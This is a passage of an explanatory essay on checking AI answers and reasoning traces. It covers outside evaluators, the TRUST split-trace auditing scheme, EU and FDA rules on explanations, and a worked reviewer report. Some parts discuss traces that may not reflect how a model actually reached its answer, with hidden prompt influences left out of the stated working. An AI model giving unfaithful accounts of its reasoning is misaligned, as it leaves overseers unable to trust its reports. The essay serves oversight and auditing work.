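The critics are right that the program falls short of what was promised, but Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, include a useful protection. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers at least know that something is missing.

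None of these evaluators checks answers for customers. A bank that doubts a loan recommendation can't ask METR's team at Anthropic to look up the trace, because the team isn't allowed to see customer data. The evaluators' reports may show how far traces from a given model can be trusted in general, which helps the bank's reviewer decide how much to rely on a trace if the developer agreed to release it.

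### Splitting a trace among several auditors

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TRUST*, propose a way to have outsiders check a trace without showing any of them the whole text. It works as follows:

1. Software divides the trace into segments and records which ones depend on which.
2. It sends each segment to the kind of auditor that suits it. A program might check arithmetic, a language model a routine inference, and a person a difficult judgement.
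3. Several auditors vote on each segment. They first submit a hash of their vote and reveal the vote later, so nobody can copy the others.
4. A segment passes if enough auditors approve it. The system then combines the segments, giving some more weight than others, into a verdict on the trace.
5. A public ledger records the votes, while the text stays elsewhere.

Huang and colleagues say that the scheme still gives correct verdicts when up to 30% of participants are malicious. This guarantee depends on how many auditors there are and how often they make mistakes. In one example, 10% of the human auditors are malicious and the honest ones are wrong 30% of the time. Suppose five people vote on a segment and at least three have to be right. Without malicious auditors, the group is right 84% of the time. With 10% malicious auditors, each vote is right with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the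 group is right 73% of the time. The scheme makes up for unreliable verdicts on single segments by combining the verdicts on many.

The calculation assumes that auditors make mistakes independently, which automated graders often don't.

Splitting also makes some faults harder to see. In derivation C, one segment might be "(410/210)^(1/5) − 1 = 14.3%", which an auditor can confirm with a calculator. Another might be "take $210m as the starting value". An auditor who hasn't seen the question can't tell that this is revenue for the wrong year. They would need the question along with that segment, which reveals a little more of the conversation. The scheme is also poorly suited to finding hidden influences. If the user's "I expect about 11%" affected the answer without appearing in the trace, it wouldn't be in any segment.

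Huang and colleagues tested TRUST on models including GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1, whose traces anyone can obtain. With a closed model, the developer would have to submit the trace, and nobody outside could be sure it was the right one. A group of auditors could also reconstruct the trace by pooling their segments.

### What the law gives

European data protection law gives individuals a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

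The CJEU held that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the firm has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, but it doesn't have to hand over the algorithm. The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is also what a reviewer tries to find out by swapping postcodes.

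Anyone who can rerun the assessment can test an explanation of that kind, such as a statement that another €200 of monthly income would have led to approval. But the customer normally can't rerun it, and a right to receive the explanation doesn't include a right to try. The *Opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour* (2024), the advice the court received before its ruling, lists checking the explanation's accuracy as one of the issues. Where a firm claims a trade secret, it has to give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. That court or authority may be able to verify the explanation, but the customer has to rely on its decision. Austrian law had generally excluded the right of access where access would endanger a trade secret, a rule that datenschutz notizen describes as illegal under EU law after the judgment.

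The right is also limited to automated decisions about people that have legal or similarly significant effects, so it does not help the analyst who asked for a firm's growth rate. A credit score can count as such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, under a 2023 ruling described by the law firm Arthur Cox.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in certain decisions, including those based on credit scoring. The bank using the system owes the explanation, not the developer of the underlying model, so the bank needs a contract that lets it provide one. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so someone might argue that it already applies, but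 a bank would probably reply that no system legally counts as high-risk until the postponed rules start. December 2027 is the safer date to plan around.

The European Commission comes much closer to having a right to verify. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. These powers are for checking that developers obey the Act and for investigating systemic risks, so the Commission is unlikely to use them to settle a dispute about one answer.

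Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice also file a report on each model with the Commission's AI Office. According to The Next Web, the report must include five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. If 10% of an evaluation's outputs were flawed, five samples would include a flawed one only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9^5).

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a more practical test to some medical software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that the clinician can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. For a drug dose, that could mean showing the patient's weight, the dose per kilogram and the guideline it came from.

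This condition concerns whether the stated reasoning is sound, not whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer. A clinician who checks the patient's weight, the guideline and the multiplication will often catch a dangerous dose, but won't learn whether the model took the dose from an earlier note.

### A report with one line for each question

A reviewer's report should address the four questions about an answer separately, because an overall verdict such as "verified" could refer to any of them. For each question, the reviewer records the evidence, method, result, confidence level and what remains unchecked.

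Suppose a model gave derivation C, which reaches the right growth rate from the wrong starting year. The reviewer has the complete response from the programming interface. The reviewer changes the 2020 revenue from $210m to $180m, so that using the wrong starting year gives a wrong answer, and asks the question 20 more times. In seven runs, the model starts from 2020 and answers 17.9%. In the other 13, it starts from 2021 and answers 14.3%.

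| Question | Evidence | Method | Result | Confidence | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer right? | Revenue figures in the question | Recalculated from 2021 revenue over four years | Yes, 14.3% | Very high | Whether the figures match the firm's accounts |
| Is the derivation sound? | Visible working | Compared each value with the question | No: it starts from 2020 and counts five years | Very high | Other kinds of question |
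| Did the stated reasons produce the answer? | Original reply and 20 new runs | Changed the 2020 revenue and compared each answer with its working | Probably: the answer matched the working in all 20 runs | Moderate | The full trace, the activations and the influence of other text in the prompt |
| Is the record genuine? | Saved response and the provider's stored copy | Watched the account holder fetch the response again | The texts match | High for the text | Which model the provider ran |

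The reviewer can let the firm publish the 14.3% figure, with the correct working in place of the model's. The firm shouldn't reuse the model's formula for other years. The mistake appeared in seven of 20 runs (95% interval 18% to 57%), so it was not a rare error. But all 20 runs used the same set of figures, and the rate could be quite different for other firms.

The third line supports a more limited claim than the first two. The new runs show that the model's answers follow its working when the figures change, so the answer in the original reply probably did too. But the runs can't rule out that the model got the original 14.3% some other way, so writing "high" on that line would overstate what the test can show.

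The last column is the easiest to neglect. METR's November report on Anthropic has a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss, and METR had secured the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material. In its updated review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR noted that it had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave certain evidence out. A reviewer of a single answer can do the same with a short note such as "Trace requested, developer refused", which is more informative than a blank cell.

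### How much checking an answer deserves

Few answers need all four lines filled in with this much care. A rough rule for the most that a check is worth is

value of a check = chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × cost of the error.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that an answer is wrong, and a check would find 80% of errors. The check is worth up to $4 if an error would cost $100, and up to $40,000 if it would cost $1m. A user might glance at the working in the first case, and can afford to hire an expert in the second.

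A trace is worth much less if the answer can be checked directly. Recalculating a growth rate takes a minute and might find 99% of errors. The remaining chance of an error is then about 0.05%, and the value of checking the trace falls from $40,000 to about $400, even with $1m at stake. There is then little point in asking the developer for a trace for a single growth rate. The same is true of a theorem with a formal proof, once someone has confirmed that the formal statement matches the theorem.

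Testing faithfulness is worth more effort when answers can't be checked directly and the model will make the same kind of decision many times. If a bank uses a model on 10,000 loan applications and the postcode changes 2% of its decisions, 200 people are affected, though each decision may look reasonable on its own. A reviewer who swaps the postcode in 300 randomly chosen applications has a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one decision change. If none changes, the bank can probably do without the developer's help. If several change, the bank has a specific reason to ask the developer for the traces behind those decisions, and it should stop relying on the model's recommendations in the meantime.
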